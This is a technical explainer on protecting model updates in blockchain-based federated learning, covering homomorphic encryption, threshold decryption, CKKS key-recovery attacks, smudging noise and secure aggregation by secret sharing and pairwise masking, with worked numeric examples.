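Suppose q = 1,000, Δ = 100 and s = 7. A client encrypts 4 with a = 123 and e = 2, which gives (541, 123). Another client encrypts 3 with a = 456 and e = −1, which gives (107, 456). Adding the pairs gives (648, 579). To decrypt, the key holder computes 648 + 579 × 7 = 4,701, which is 701 modulo 1,000. CKKS divides this by 100 and returns 7.01, while BFV also rounds and returns 7.

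In the real schemes, s, a, e and m are polynomials, often with 8,192 or 16,384 coefficients. Each coefficient of m can hold one entry of a model update, a technique called packing, so adding two ciphertexts adds thousands of pairs of entries.

### Ciphertext sizes and timings

Packing greatly affects encryption time and ciphertext size. *SenseCrypt* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured both for Paillier and CKKS when encrypting different quantities of numbers.

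| Numbers encrypted | Paillier time | Paillier size | CKKS time | CKKS size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 s | 768 bytes | 0.007 s | 333,324 bytes |
| 10,000 | 3,926 s | 7.7 MB | 0.026 s | 1.0 MB |

The last CKKS size is most likely 1 MB, not the roughly 10 gigabytes that *SenseCrypt* lists. The paper gives it as 1,002,800 bytes "× 10000", on the assumption that every number needs its own ciphertext. But 1,002,800 bytes is almost exactly the size of three ciphertexts, and the encryption time hardly grew, which is consistent with packing the 10,000 numbers into three ciphertexts of up to 4,096 numbers each. The Paillier size also suggests a 3,072-bit key, because the 2,048-bit key that the paper mentions would produce 512-byte ciphertexts.

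At these rates, an update to McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network would take about a week to encrypt with Paillier and would grow from 6.7 MB to 1.3 GB. With packed CKKS, encryption would take a few seconds and the update would grow to about 136 MB.

Clients can also pack many entries into one Paillier plaintext. If each entry takes up 32 bits, including spare room for the sum, a 3,072-bit plaintext holds 96 entries. The same update would then be about 13 MB, less than with CKKS, but encrypting it would still take nearly two hours. Clients would also have to round their entries to fit. *SenseCrypt* describes an early system of this kind, BatchCrypt, in which adding negative numbers could cause overflow errors.

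*SenseCrypt* encrypts only the entries that affect the loss most. Each client chooses its own entries, so they don't line up across clients for packing, and the system encrypts each number separately with Paillier. Even with this partial encryption, a client in one test spent an average of 87 seconds encrypting after 7 seconds of training. The weakest devices encrypted as little as 3–6% of their entries. Li, Yan and colleagues tested the protection against an attack that infers which labels a batch contains, and encryption made the attack much worse at counting how many examples had each label. They did not test exact attacks such as peeling. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because anyone reading a ledger would see the other 94% or more of those weakest devices' entries in plaintext.

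Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, also reduce the upload size, by having clients encrypt updates with PASTA, an ordinary cipher with compact ciphertexts, and send the PASTA key encrypted under BFV. The server then removes the PASTA layer, leaving the updates encrypted under BFV, and adds them. This suits weak devices and a powerful server. On a blockchain, every validator that checked the sum would have to repeat the server's heavy computation.

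### Who holds the secret key

With homomorphic encryption, anyone who has both the secret key and a client's ciphertext can read that client's update. Everyone can get the ciphertexts from a ledger, so anyone who has the secret key can read every update stored there.

In many designs, all the clients share one secret key and keep it from the server. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues explain that this works in ordinary federated learning if clients send their ciphertexts over private channels and none of them colludes with the server. The server then can't decrypt the ciphertexts it collects, and the clients, who hold the key, receive only the encrypted sum. If ten hospitals post their ciphertexts to a ledger instead, each hospital can download the other nine's and decrypt them with the shared key without anyone noticing. One stolen copy of the key would also expose every update in every round.

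The clients could give the key to a separate organisation that decrypts only the sum. *SenseCrypt* proposes such a key server as protection against dishonest clients. Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, warns that when a single party can decrypt, only the software restricts it to the total, and decrypting individual updates is "not something the cryptography prevents". The key server could copy the individual ciphertexts from the ledger and decrypt them without anyone's help, so the clients would have to trust it as much as they would trust an ordinary aggregation server.

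Threshold decryption avoids both problems by never putting the whole key in one place. In the basic version, each client i generates its own key share sᵢ, and the secret key is the sum of the shares. To decrypt a ciphertext (c₀, c₁), each client posts a partial decryption

hᵢ = sᵢ·c₁ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is fresh random noise. Anyone can add c₀ and all the partial decryptions to get Δm plus some noise.

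Suppose two clients hold shares of 3 and 4, which add up to the key of 7 in the example above. For the ciphertext (648, 579), their partial decryptions without noise would be 737 and 316. Adding 648, 737 and 316 gives 701 modulo 1,000, as before. Each client has to add noise to its partial decryption because otherwise anyone who sees 737 and 579 could solve 579 × s = 737 modulo 1,000 and find that the first client's share is 3.

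The basic version stops working if a single client goes offline. In *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025), the clients exchange pieces of their shares during setup, so that any k of the N clients can decrypt. Fewer than k clients learn nothing about the key from the pieces they hold.

### What colluding share holders can do

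If any six of ten hospitals can decrypt the sum, any six can also decrypt an individual update. They can do this on their copies of the ledger without leaving a trace. If decryption required all ten hospitals, one honest hospital could prevent this, but one broken server would halt training.

The ledger's permanence makes the choice harder, because the ciphertexts remain available long after training. If six of the hospitals merge, or an attacker breaks into six of their systems years later, their old shares can still decrypt those ciphertexts. The hospitals can reduce this risk by generating new keys for each round and destroying the previous shares. With a threshold of six, at least five hospitals must destroy theirs, or an attacker could still collect six.

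A dishonest server can also trick honest share holders. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) point out in *HE-OFT* that the server could present any ciphertext for decryption, and the clients in their system could not tell it from a legitimate request. With a ledger, a hospital can add up the posted ciphertexts itself before it posts a partial decryption, and refuse to decrypt anything except the result. *PoCoFL* similarly requires that the sum contain exactly the ciphertexts the system admitted, and that the published model follow from a valid threshold decryption. Its proofs cover compliance with these requirements but not the secrecy of the updates.

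No threshold protects a client if all the others collude, because they can subtract their own updates from the decrypted sum. Kanpak and colleagues prevent this by never decrypting the shared part of the model. Each client trains alone and uploads one encrypted update for the model's final layer. Later, a client can send an encrypted query, and a quorum of clients returns only the predicted label. The system was 61–79% accurate on five tasks, compared with 20–48% for a client training alone. But a query took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core, or 1 to 4 minutes with a graphics processor, and clients have only one round to learn from one another.

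### When the decrypted sum gives away the key

Even if nobody misuses a key share, the published sum can reveal the secret key. The usual security proofs define an attacker in a way that does not rule this out.

The standard definition of security, IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), is a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to say which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing. The attacker can encrypt as many other messages as it likes but never sees a decryption. A reader of the ledger does see one, because the key holders post the decrypted sum beside the ciphertexts that went into it.

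In 2021, Li and Micciancio, in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that this is enough to break CKKS. The toy example shows how. The ledger contains the summed ciphertext (648, 579), and the key holders publish the CKKS result, 7.01. A reader multiplies 7.01 by Δ to get 701 and writes

648 + 579·s = 701 (mod 1000)

The only solution is s = 7, the secret key. The reader could find it only because the published result included its tiny error, which looks like harmless rounding. If the key holders had published 7 without the error, as in BFV, the reader would have put 700 on the right-hand side and found the wrong key, 988.

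With real keys, the reader has thousands of unknowns but also thousands of equations, and can solve them with standard algebra. Li and Micciancio recovered complete keys from four major software libraries (HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE) with modest running times. Their tests included averages, the operation that federated learning uses. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a case much like a shared ledger, in which several organisations encrypt data under one public key, and one of them uses the decrypted model to recover the secret key and read the others' data.

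*Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) responded to the attack by examining which uses of CKKS it affects. If a hospital sends encrypted data to a cloud service and keeps the decrypted answer to itself, the service lacks the decrypted values it would need for the attack. A federation that publishes its decrypted sums does not have this protection.

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker may also combine ciphertexts and see some decryptions. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and the game encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second. Under the rule as stated in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026), the attacker gets a decryption only if both sets of messages should give the same answer. For example, it could submit the pairs (4, 5) and (7, 6) and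 ask for the sum, because 4 + 7 and 5 + 6 are both 11. An answer of exactly 11 doesn't reveal which messages were encrypted, but an approximate answer such as 11.02 might.

Paillier has no error term, so this attack does not apply to it. Two papers in 2024 showed that BFV and similar schemes can leak their keys if decryption sometimes fails, although cryptographers had thought BFV was safe too because it rounds the error away. In the toy example, an error of 50 or more would make BFV round to the wrong whole number. An attacker who can cause such failures learns how large the error is and eventually recovers the key. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024) reports that threshold versions are especially vulnerable.

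### Smudging noise

The usual remedy is to add much larger noise during decryption to mask the original error. Cryptographers call this smudging or noise flooding. In threshold decryption, this noise is the eᵢ that each client adds to its partial decryption. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024) note that a 2022 paper proved CKKS secure under the stronger definition when enough Gaussian noise is added. The calculation uses differential privacy, but here the noise protects the key rather than the people in the training data.

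*A Critical Look* follows a recommendation that the variance of the noise be 2^λ times that of the ciphertext's own error, where λ is the security level. At the common level of 128, the noise's standard deviation is 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) times the error's. The clients must scale the message up by a similar factor to keep it readable, which requires a larger q and makes the ciphertexts larger. In their later paper, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues say this can easily double the data the clients transmit.

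Aggregation is still practical for organisations with good connections. In *A Critical Look*, 16 clients aggregated updates of 1,638,400 entries with 45 bits of precision. On one core of a laptop processor, each client took 1.1 seconds to encrypt its update and 2.5 seconds to do its part of the joint decryption. CKKS and BFV performed about equally well, although an earlier paper had predicted that smudging would ruin CKKS's precision. With the 240-bit q used here, each entry takes 60 bytes, so a client's encrypted update would be about 98 MB. If the clients also post their partial decryptions, each partial decryption adds another 49 MB.

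Adding less noise is risky. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Nabokov (2024) recovered keys from systems that set the noise by the average error instead of the largest possible one. Share holders should also refuse to decrypt the same ciphertext repeatedly, because the fresh noise added each time averages out.

The September 2026 design by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues removes the original error instead of covering it with much larger noise. Each client encrypts with its own secret key and stores the error it used. During joint decryption, the clients subtract the total error, using random-looking shares so that no client reveals its own error. They then need to add only ordinary-sized noise. The ciphertexts are also about half as large, because the clients can regenerate the random part a from a short shared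 key instead of sending it. However, the method works only for averages and similar sums, and its proof assumes that every participant follows the protocol.

### Encrypted blockchain systems

Sameera and colleagues count 14 papers from 2021 to 2023 that use homomorphic encryption in blockchain-based federated learning. One of the best-known designs, DeepChain, was proposed earlier, by Weng and colleagues in 2018, and uses a threshold version of Paillier encryption. Participants post encrypted gradients to a blockchain, workers add them up, and enough participants together decrypt the sum. This suits a blockchain, where everyone can see the ciphertexts, because no single participant can decrypt them. Participants also put down deposits, which they lose if they misbehave. Paillier's large ciphertexts and slow encryption limit the size of the model.

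More recent systems try to filter out bad updates as well as hide them. Chhetri and colleagues describe several:

- **BPFL**, by Wang and colleagues, is for connected vehicles. It combines homomorphic encryption with Multi-Krum, a rule that discards updates lying far from the others.
- **PBFL**, by Miao and colleagues, encrypts gradients with CKKS and rejects those that point in a suspicious direction, measured by cosine similarity. It suits clients with similar data.
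- **Sun and colleagues** use BCP, another additive scheme, and a second blockchain on which they audit the quality of the gradients. The audit was more than 92% accurate, falling to 90% during a poisoning attack.
- **ESB-FL**, by Chen and colleagues, uses a lightweight scheme in which only a designated party can decrypt the result.

Chhetri and colleagues say that BPFL reduces running time and that ESB-FL needs little communication, but they give no timings or ciphertext sizes for any of the four. They also do not say who holds the keys in BPFL or PBFL. This matters particularly for PBFL, because if its key holders publish CKKS results without smudging noise, the 2021 attack could expose every gradient on the chain.

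Outside federated learning, *A Threshold Homomorphic Blockchain Architecture for Secure and Scalable IoT Sensor Data* (2026) applies threshold decryption to sensor readings. Adding up readings takes much less computation than adding up model updates, because each device contributes a few numbers instead of millions.

### Ciphertexts that outlast their encryption

A ciphertext on a ledger has to stay secure for as long as the training data is sensitive, which for medical records may be a lifetime. A large quantum computer could break Paillier by factoring n. It could also break ElGamal, an older scheme that some designs adapt for addition, by solving the different problem that ElGamal relies on. Threshold decryption would not help, because the attacker could calculate the secret key from the public key on the ledger without anyone's share.

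Security specialists use the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for copying encrypted data now and waiting for the means to read it. Mascelli and Rodden (2025) examine this risk for distributed ledgers in *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a staff working paper from the US Federal Reserve. Using Bitcoin as their example, they conclude that its maintainers could adopt new cryptography to keep the network secure. That would not protect data already on the ledger, since anyone may have kept a copy, and they found few ways to reduce this risk. Bitcoin signs its transactions but doesn't encrypt them, so they are already public (*Federal Reserve Researchers Warn of Quantum Threat to Bitcoin Privacy*, 2025). Decrypting a ledger of encrypted model updates would reveal much more.

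CKKS and BFV are lattice-based schemes, a family that cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its model Claude, that in theory weakens the assumption that they do. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the algorithm solves variants of ring learning with errors in quasi-polynomial time, so their difficulty grows much more slowly with the degree of the polynomials than cryptographers had believed. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the proofs are computer-checked.

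The algorithm currently has no practical use. It beats older attacks only for keys far larger than those of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the current US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes an MIT cryptographer who said the algorithm would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". A review group of 21 cryptographers concluded that ML-KEM is not broken.

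That conclusion may not apply to homomorphic encryption, because the new algorithm's advantage grows with the number of coefficients in the polynomials. ML-KEM uses 256, while the CKKS and BFV examples above use 8,192 or 16,384. Someone would have to calculate how much computation the attack needs at those sizes before a hospital could rely on CKKS for several decades.

The older schemes may have more immediate problems. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography outside the US post-quantum standards. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the companies have not named the affected algorithms or said whether an attack needs a quantum computer, so outsiders cannot tell whether Paillier or ElGamal is affected.

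Designers can avoid depending on any of these predictions by posting only blinded commitments on the chain and deleting the off-chain ciphertexts once everyone has checked the sum. An attacker would then have to copy the ciphertexts during the round. The drawback is that nobody could repeat the aggregation later.

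## Secure multiparty computation: splitting or masking updates so that only the sum appears

With homomorphic encryption, somebody always holds all or part of a key that could decrypt the individual updates on the ledger. Clients can avoid needing such a key by splitting each update into random-looking pieces that go to different parties, or by masking their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total.

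Splitting and masking are both forms of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982. General-purpose versions can train a whole model, but *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes them as impractical for large federations because the parties have to exchange so much data. Federated learning mostly needs addition, so designers use simpler protocols, called secure aggregation, that reveal the sum of the updates but no single update.

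### Splitting an update into shares

Suppose three clients have updates of 5, 9 and 4 and want to publish only the total, 18. A committee of three members, A, B and C, will do the adding. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Client 1 picks 31 and 58 at random, then chooses 16 so that the three numbers add up to 105, which is 5 modulo 100. It gives each member one of these numbers, called shares. The other clients split their updates the same way.

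| | A | B | C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 31 | 58 | 16 | 5 |
| Client 2 | 74 | 12 | 23 | 9 |
| Client 3 | 45 | 90 | 69 | 4 |
| Member's total | 50 | 60 | 8 | 18 |

Each member publishes only the total in the last row. Even if A and B combine their shares, no amount of computing power would let them work out client 1's update, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99 and each possibility gives a different update.

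The drawback is that all three members have to answer. Shamir's secret sharing, from 1979, works with any t of them. The client draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at its secret number s, and gives each member a different point on the curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here p is a prime number and the client picks a₁ to aₜ₋₁ at random. With t = 2 the curve is a straight line, so two points determine it. A single point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

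With p = 101, client 1 might choose the line 5 + 20x and give the three members the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 25, 45 and 65. If the other clients choose 9 + 31x and 4 + 60x, the members' totals modulo 101 are 28, 38 and 48. These totals lie on the line 18 + 10x, which is the sum of the clients' lines modulo 101, so any two of them are enough to recover the sum of the updates, 18.

Any t members who collude can also reconstruct each client's update, as with threshold decryption. Clients have to encrypt each share for the member who receives it. If they posted the shares to a ledger in plaintext, anyone who could read the ledger could reconstruct the updates.

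### DisAgg

*DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) applies secret sharing to very large groups of phones. A server picks some of the clients at random to act as aggregators. Each of the other clients splits its update and sends every aggregator an encrypted share through the server. The aggregators add up their shares and return the totals, from which the server reconstructs the sum. In the main tests, Mehmood and colleagues assumed that 10% of the clients collude, and chose enough aggregators that the chance of too many of them being colluders was about one in a trillion.

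For 100,000 clients and a model with 100,000 weights, one round of DisAgg took 65 seconds, compared with 298 seconds for OPA, a 2024 protocol in which a committee helps the server remove masks. Most of the reduction was in the server's computation, which fell from 211 seconds to 9. The 830 aggregators each took 19 seconds instead of 0.2. Mehmood and colleagues ran the computation on a single machine and estimated the communication time from typical 5G speeds, so real phones might perform differently. When 10% of the clients had slow 3G connections, DisAgg was slower than OPA unless it treated those clients as dropouts.

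DisAgg has no ledger, and its shares would be too large to store on one. In the largest case Mehmood and colleagues modelled, with a million clients and a million weights, each of 1,607 aggregators would download more than 12 gigabytes per round, for a total of over 19 terabytes. With more aggregators, each would download only about 269 megabytes, but the total would stay above 16 terabytes. Participants could still use a ledger to record the random seed for selecting aggregators. Mehmood and colleagues say that everyone needs a shared seed from a trusted source if the server might cheat.

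### Masks that cancel

Pairwise masking needs no committee. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known version, SecAgg, developed at Google. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

In the example, clients 1 and 2 agree on 37, clients 1 and 3 on 82, and clients 2 and 3 on 15. The client with the lower number adds the mask. Modulo 100, they post:

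- Client 1: 5 + 37 + 82 = 24
- Client 2: 9 − 37 + 15 = 87
- Client 3: 4 − 82 − 15 = 7

The posted values add up to 118, or 18 modulo 100, which is the sum of the real updates. A reader who sees the 24 learns nothing about client 1's update, since the right masks could turn any number into 24. From all three values, the reader learns only that the updates add up to 18.

In general, client i posts

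yᵢ = xᵢ + Σ(j > i) mᵢⱼ − Σ(j < i) mᵢⱼ (mod R)

where xᵢ is its update and mᵢⱼ is the mask it shares with client j. As with Paillier, the entries have to be whole numbers, and R has to be larger than any possible sum.

A mask has to be as long as the update, but clients do not need to send each other anything that long. Each client posts a public key and keeps the matching secret key to itself. In Diffie–Hellman key agreement, client 1 combines its secret key with client 2's public key, client 2 does the reverse, and both get the same short seed. Each then uses a pseudorandom generator to expand the seed into a full-length mask.

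Masking adds little data. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, each client transfers 1.73 times as much as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus needed to hold the sum. Adding 1,024 such entries can produce a 26-bit number, so each masked entry takes 26 bits instead of 16. The total is about 3.5 bytes per entry, compared with 60 bytes for the CKKS and BFV ciphertexts in the 16-client test described earlier, although those carried more precise numbers.

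### When a transaction arrives late

Masks cancel only if everyone submits. Suppose client 3 misses the deadline, perhaps because it offered too low a fee or lost its connection, and the ledger holds only the 24 and the 87. These add up to 11 modulo 100 instead of 14, the sum of the updates from clients 1 and 2, because the total still includes the masks they share with client 3. To correct the total, clients 1 and 2 reveal the 82 and the 15. Anyone can then subtract both from 11 to get −86, which is 14 modulo 100.

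Then client 3's transaction arrives with the value 7. Every reader already knows its two masks and can add them back:

7 + 82 + 15 = 104, or 4 modulo 100

Client 3 followed the protocol, but its update is now public only because it was slow. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), an earlier and shorter paper, describes the same failure with a server, which might miss an update by accident or pretend to have missed it. In that case one organisation learns the 4, whereas a ledger reveals it to everyone and keeps the evidence permanently. A smart contract could reject the late transaction, but the nodes that passed it on would already have seen the 7.

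### A second, personal mask

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by having each client also add a personal mask that it shares with nobody. Suppose the three clients choose 50, 21 and 66.

| Client | Update with shared masks | Personal mask | Posted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| 2 | 87 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 66 | 73 |

If all three submit on time, the posted values add up to 55 modulo 100. The clients then reveal the personal masks, which add up to 37, and the difference is 18.

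If client 3 misses the deadline, the other two masked values add up to 82. Clients 1 and 2 reveal their personal masks, 50 and 21, and the masks they share with client 3, 82 and 15. Subtracting all four modulo 100 leaves 14, the sum of the two clients' updates. When client 3's masked value, 73, arrives late, a reader can add back the 82 and the 15 but gets only 70, which is client 3's update, 4, plus its personal mask, 66. The reader can't recover the update without knowing that mask.

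A client might also disappear after submitting its update but before revealing its personal mask. At the start of the round, each client therefore gives the others Shamir shares of both its personal mask and the secret key that produces its shared masks. The others release their shares of the personal mask if the client's update arrives on time, and their shares of the key if it does not. Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, stress that nobody may reconstruct both secrets for the same client in the same round, because together they could expose its update.

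On a ledger, clients must also generate new keys for every round, as they do in Rajabi and Toorani's system. Suppose client 3 reuses its key, submits on time in round 1 and drops out in round 2. Its personal mask from round 1 is already public. When the others reconstruct its key in round 2, anyone who can read the ledger can recreate the shared masks from round 1 and recover client 3's update from that round.

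A late update should also be left out of a finished sum, because readers could subtract the old total from the new one to recover that update, as they could with a corrected average.

### One list for everyone

A dishonest server can try to obtain both secrets by telling clients different things. With ten clients and a threshold of five, it could tell five of them that client 3 had submitted and the other five that client 3 had dropped out. The first group would release enough shares to reconstruct client 3's personal mask, and the second enough to reconstruct its key. The 2016 paper by Bonawitz and colleagues deals with this by raising the threshold. Anything above half the clients is enough if the server reports dropouts honestly, but the threshold has to rise to two thirds if the server may lie about them, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. The 2017 version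 adds a step in which the clients sign the list of survivors before they release any shares.

Committee-based protocols have a similar weakness. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how a malicious server could put honest committee members on the dropout list while they are still online.

A ledger can give every client the same list of survivors. A smart contract closes submissions at a certain block, and the survivors are the clients whose updates were recorded by then. Nobody can then tell client 1 that client 3 submitted and tell client 2 that it did not, as long as the clients check the chain themselves instead of trusting one node's account of it.

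They also have to wait until the list is final, because some blockchains occasionally replace their newest blocks. Suppose client 3's update is missing from the latest block, and the others release their shares of its key. If the network then switches to a competing block that includes the update, finishing the round would also require client 3's personal mask. The clients would have to abandon the round to protect the update.

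The ledger can also hold the clients' public keys. The 2017 protocol assumes a public bulletin board where each client can register keys only for itself, so that a server cannot impersonate it. This does not stop one person from registering many times. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, warns that a malicious server could invent many clients and group a real one with them. It would know every invented update and could subtract them from the sum, leaving the real client's update. Gilbert says Google's protocol depends on a server that follows the rules, but the 2017 paper also gives a variant that protects against a dishonest server if the registration is sound. On a public chain, where new accounts cost almost nothing, a project would need a gatekeeper such as the licensing body in TBFL.

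### Several transactions in every round

A simple design needs one transaction per client in each training round. With double masking and a ledger, each client needs about four:

1. It posts its public keys.
2. It posts encrypted shares of its two secrets, one set for each of the other clients.
3. It posts its masked update.
4. After the list closes, it posts the shares that the others need to remove the remaining masks.

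Ten hospitals would make 40 transactions per training round and 4,000 over 100 rounds, waiting for the network to confirm each step before starting the next. The second step grows fastest as clients are added. Ten hospitals post 90 sets of shares, but 1,000 clients would post 999,000. Newer protocols reduce this number by having each client share masks with only a few neighbours. Rajabi and Toorani did this for hospitals that analyse brain recordings and tested their system with up to 70 clients.

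Anyone who checks the sum also has to regenerate the masks. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), this work grows with the square of the number of clients and takes up most of SecAgg's running time. On a blockchain, every validator that checked the result would have to repeat this work.

*LightSecAgg* avoids most of this work. Each client picks one mask and secret-shares it, and the survivors reveal only the sum of their masks. If there are three clients and client 3 is late, the others reveal the sum of masks 1 and 2, which does not help anyone remove mask 3. They must do this for only one list of survivors, because if they later revealed the sum of all three masks, anyone with both sums could subtract to find client 3's mask. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme of this type that keeps each mask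 secret from up to T colluding clients, however much computing power they have. It uses N(T + 1) random numbers per entry for N clients, or 40 for ten clients and up to three colluders.

### How long the masks last

The ledger keeps the masked updates, so they stay private only while nobody can recreate the masks. In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who breaks into the server after the clients have exchanged keys gains nothing, even with a log of all the communication. This is useful on a blockchain because the ledger is such a log.

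However, an attacker with a large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, calculate the seeds from the public keys on the ledger, recreate the shared masks and subtract them. Secret sharing itself withstands unlimited computing power, but a quantum computer might also break the encryption that protects a share on its way to a committee member.

A small group could avoid the problem by using random masks of the same length as the updates and exchanging them privately, away from the ledger. Ten hospitals training McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network would form 45 pairs, each with a mask of about 6.7 megabytes, for a total of about 300 megabytes per round. If the hospitals then deleted the masks, no future computer could recover an individual update from the ledger. They would have to exchange the masks in a way that an attacker could not record and decrypt later, and secret-share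 them so that the sum could still be recovered if a hospital dropped out.

### Adding numbers on Ethereum

Ismayilov and Ozturan (2023), in *Trustless Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation on Ethereum with Hypercube Network Topology*, designed a protocol in which a smart contract coordinates the participants, who compute the sum themselves without a server or committee. Participants are numbered in binary. In each stage, they exchange running totals in pairs whose numbers differ in only one digit, using a different digit each stage. With four participants, 00 exchanges first with 01 and then with 10, and everyone has the total after two stages. For 128 participants, seven stages are enough.

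To hide its value x, each participant picks a random number e. The group runs the procedure twice in parallel, once to add up everyone's x + e and once to add up everyone's e, and subtracts the second total from the first. The second run uses the pairings in reverse order, so each participant starts with a different partner than in the first. For example, if participant 00 has x = 5 and e = 60, it sends 65 to 01 and 60 to 10. Neither 01 nor 10 can calculate the 5 alone, but they can if they compare what they received.

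All messages pass through the contract in encrypted form. At every stage, each participant also submits two zero-knowledge proofs that it has added correctly. Generating a proof on a laptop took 88 seconds on average, so with 128 participants, each would spend about 20 minutes on its 14 proofs. At the December 2022 prices that Ismayilov and Ozturan use, each participant would pay $0.17 for registration and $1.72 per stage, or about $12 in total.

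That pays for the sum of one number from each participant. A client that repeated the procedure for every weight in the digit-recognition network would pay about $20 million per round. Ismayilov and Ozturan suggest extending the protocol to lists of numbers. At present, the number of participants must also be a power of two, and a single dropout stops the calculation. The protocol is better suited to votes or survey answers than to model updates. It scales better than an earlier protocol for households that share energy storage. The earlier protocol used general-purpose secret sharing, and Ismayilov and Ozturan report that it exceeded Ethereum's computation limits with more than 25 parties.

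### Blockchain systems that use the name

Sameera and colleagues describe five blockchain-based federated learning systems under the heading of secure multiparty computation. Two of them, PFLM by Jiang and colleagues and a system by Fang and colleagues, use SecAgg. PFLM adds a variant of ElGamal encryption to check the aggregated result. Fang and colleagues use the blockchain to detect tampering with the shared gradients, which they compress to save bandwidth. A third system, designed by Kalapaaking and colleagues for hospitals, uses multiparty computation to test models and to aggregate them.

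Sameera and colleagues say that the SecAgg systems store collaboratively shared secret keys using the blockchain. This is safe only if the clients encrypt the shares first, because anyone who can read the ledger could reconstruct the keys from plaintext shares.

The other two systems do not appear to hide updates from the participants. In a 2020 design by Li and colleagues, a committee validates the updates in each round and rejects bad ones. Sameera and colleagues mention no method for hiding the updates from this committee, so its members presumably read them in plaintext, like the miners in BlockFL. (Biscotti, by contrast, combines its committees with secret sharing and noise.) In the "secure multiparty learning" system by Wang and colleagues, clients distribute their trained models through the blockchain, and other clients run them. Having several parties take part does not by itself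 make either system secure multiparty computation.

### What the sum gives away

Even a perfect protocol reveals the sum. As with homomorphic encryption, the sum gives away a client's update if the group has only two members or if all the others collude. A smaller coalition learns less. If seven out of ten hospitals pool their updates, they learn only the sum of the other three hospitals' updates.

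A sum can also expose training data without anyone separating the clients. If eight clients each compute one FedSGD gradient on 16 images, the weighted average of their gradients equals the gradient of a single batch of 128. The peeling attack described earlier recovered about 95% of the ImageNet photographs in batches of that size. Secure aggregation would then hide which client a photograph came from, but not the photograph itself. The rounding that masking requires might disrupt an attack that relies on such exact values. Long local training would also help, since the average of several FedAvg updates is not the gradient of any one batch.

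Bonawitz and colleagues make the same distinction for text. The server can tell from the sum that at least one client in the group typed a particular word, but not which client.

This also allows a form of membership inference. In the earlier model that predicts gender from the places people visit, if the summed gradient is zero for a place that a person often visits, that person's full record was almost certainly not in the data. If the gradient is nonzero for all of the person's places, the record may have been there, or other people may together have visited the same places. The second explanation becomes more likely as the group grows, so large groups protect people with common habits well. But someone who visits a place where nobody else goes remains detectable even in a sum over thousands of clients.

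An attacker can learn more by comparing the sums from rounds with different participants. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 submit 5, 9 and 4 in one round, and only clients 1 and 2 take part in the next. If those two sent the same updates again, the sums would be 18 and 14, and the difference would be client 3's update, 4. In practice, their updates change between rounds. If client 1 sends 6 instead of 5, the second sum is 15 and the attacker estimates client 3's update as 3. The error equals the total change in the other clients' updates.

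Liu and colleagues describe this case for clients that send their whole models instead of updates. They say that if the first two clients' models hardly change between rounds, as often happens near the end of training, a server can reconstruct the third client's model with a very small error. But an error that is small for a model may be large for an update. Suppose a weight in the shared model is 0.500 and client 3 trains it to 0.504. An estimate that is off by 0.002 is within half a percent of the client's weight, but the error is half the size of the 0.004 update. An attack that needs an accurate gradient would probably fail with an error that large.

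A ledger gives the attacker many more rounds to compare, because the list that prevents lies about dropouts also records who contributed to every sum. If each of ten clients repeated its own update in every round, the attacker could solve for all ten updates from ten sums with suitably different participants. Real updates change, so the attacker would get only estimates, but averaging over many rounds could show how one client's updates typically differ from the rest.

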